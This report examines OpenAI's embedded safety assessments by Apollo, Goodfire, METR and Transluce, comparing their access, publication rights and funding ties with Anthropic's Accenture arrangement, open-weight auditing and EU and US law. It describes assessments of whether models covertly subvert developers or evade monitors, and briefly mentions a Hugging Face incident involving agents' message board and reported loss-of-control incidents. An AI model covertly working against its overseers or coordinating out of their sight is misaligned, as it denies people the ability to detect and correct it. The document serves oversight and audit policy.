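OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced assessments by four organisations. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a laboratory with access to its internal systems for a set period. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose post on the programme quotes the announcements at length, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe what each organisation will do:

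| Assessor | Remit | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining the model's internal activity | Internal models and systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, trajectories and monitoring records from that run |
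| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Selected models, evaluations, past transcripts and safety documentation |

Apollo Research's assessment is the largest with a published size. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is roughly 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. The team will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests don't cause them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal an attempt.

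UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that Apollo will see records of reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and the rewards, and can send prompts to intermediate checkpoints. Apollo could use the training records to check whether attempts that mention a particular motive tend to receive lower rewards. It would also need to know what text the grader received, because a low reward might have another cause. OpenAI can withhold data for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because it can't technically provide them, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

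METR can set its own priorities within the run it is examining. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this examination is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitoring system but have not settled its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December and covers a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Both organisations intend to carry out a more complete assessment early in 2027, including how OpenAI uses evaluation results when it decides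 whether to release a model.

### What the assessors can publish

Apollo plans to publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how such redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do after their pilot. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) points out that missing evidence could still prevent other researchers from checking how Apollo reached a conclusion.

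Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can't publish the claim. It can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

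Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions by OpenAI, and can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also disclose what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about internal-only models, so if it found that such a model tended to attack other companies' systems, the public would not learn of it from the report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version and can hear disputes about access and redactions.

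Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it also plans to publish some of its findings. Its work could make models safer without outsiders learning much about them.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding about a model's honesty, which would help users judge its answers. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January, so its findings can't appear before 2027, and Apollo's four months end later.

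### "Employee-like access"

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same criticism of the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

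Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI must approve them. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, an assessor who could speak only to the leaders responsible for incidents would not have heard about the agents' message board, which other staff had already seen.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

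Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were more critical. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work, and he worries that the firings will discourage other employees from speaking openly. The three may hold a grudge, but Transluce has no such motive, and its account of its own access supports their main point.

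Mowshowitz considers the four assessors credible and is glad the work is happening, but he objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. A year earlier, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered companies' governance or their compliance with safety frameworks. Apollo has much more access than outsiders usually had in the past, but the programme falls short of AAL-2 because it does not cover the whole company.

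### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic has promised broader access but has chosen an evaluator with commercial ties to it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's embedded evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. The first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work.

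Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. A harsh report could damage the wider partnership and cost Accenture more than its fee. A reader of a favourable report could not rule out that Accenture had held back, although these business ties don't mean that it will.

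The argument for using a large firm is its capacity, since a laboratory with thousands of staff produces more records than a few nonprofit researchers can read. Brundage and colleagues identify the shortage of qualified auditors as an urgent problem. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Anthropic would then not pay these auditors directly, but their work would be limited to what donors will fund.

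Transluce is not accepting payment for its work at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

A company can influence the text of an assessment it did not pay for. METR received no payment for its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version. The assessment covered the model's ability to speed up AI research, not its alignment.

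### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

There appear to be no published terms for embedded assessors at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, though Google and Meta took part in METR's exercise early in 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR model access and tokens, but this does not show whether METR had access to xAI's training records or staff.

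METR has also assessed models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and it says the companies were not involved. It could work without them because they publish the weights of many of their models. An outsider can run such a model in a deterministic mode, resample its reasoning and examine every layer. Transluce's published terms for OpenAI's models do not include this access. However, the weights contain no record of training, so an auditor who can repeat an open model's answer exactly still cannot find out whether a grader saw the chain of thought.

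### Which questions each arrangement can answer

The table compares what an outsider could establish under each arrangement's announced terms. "Partly" in the column for repeating an output means the assessor can query the model again but may not reproduce the exact text.

| Arrangement | Same output again? | Stated model and settings? | What produced the answer? | Anything abnormal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
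| Internal audit (proposed) | For the board only | For the board only | For the board only | For the board only |
| Hugging Face investigation | No, for the main model | Only from OpenAI's records | Partly, by reading the reasoning | Yes, within seven agreed questions |
| METR and Redwood pilot | Outside its remit | Outside its remit | Outside its remit | Partly, by testing the monitors |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Partly | Outside its remit | Partly, for signs of subversion | Yes, for agreed models and periods |
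| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Outside its remit | Partly, from internal activity | Yes, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Partly | Outside its remit | Partly, by experiments on checkpoints | Yes, in one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Partly | Outside its remit | Partly, from raw chains of thought | Partly, from selected evaluations and past transcripts |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Possible with employee-level access | Possible with employee-level access | Possible with employee-level access | Possible with employee-level access |
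| Open weights, no company involvement | Yes, on the outsider's own machines | Yes, if the service discloses its settings | Partly, by resampling | No, for training |

None of the four remits at OpenAI includes checking that logged outputs came from the stated model and settings. A verifier could check this on site with a method such as Token-DiFR, so the weights would not have to leave the building.

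### What companies have to do

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. In September, AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent external auditors. NDTV Profit reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, and that the accord is not legally enforceable. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord.

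The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, goes further. It requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code does not specify who must do the assessment, so an internal audit team would qualify.

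Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the law behind the code, the European Commission can also demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model, request access to it, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These experts could investigate several of the audit questions without the company's consent, but their findings would go to the Commission, which need not publish them in full.

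The Act's logging rules are less useful for auditing a laboratory. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. "High-risk" refers mainly to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so these articles don't require a developer to log its training runs. They also don't list the seeds, kernels and batch sizes that exact replay would need. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

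California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these narrowly, covering death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation and injured nobody, so the law did not require a report.

Illinois SB 315 and California's registry of auditors also concern outside scrutiny of AI. How useful such measures are for auditing a model's reasoning depends on whether they give auditors a right to see trajectories, grader inputs and unredacted logs. A registry alone can help a company or regulator find an auditor, but it doesn't require a laboratory to open its records.

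In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to produce internal records, so the case could reveal evidence that OpenAI would not let an embedded assessor publish.
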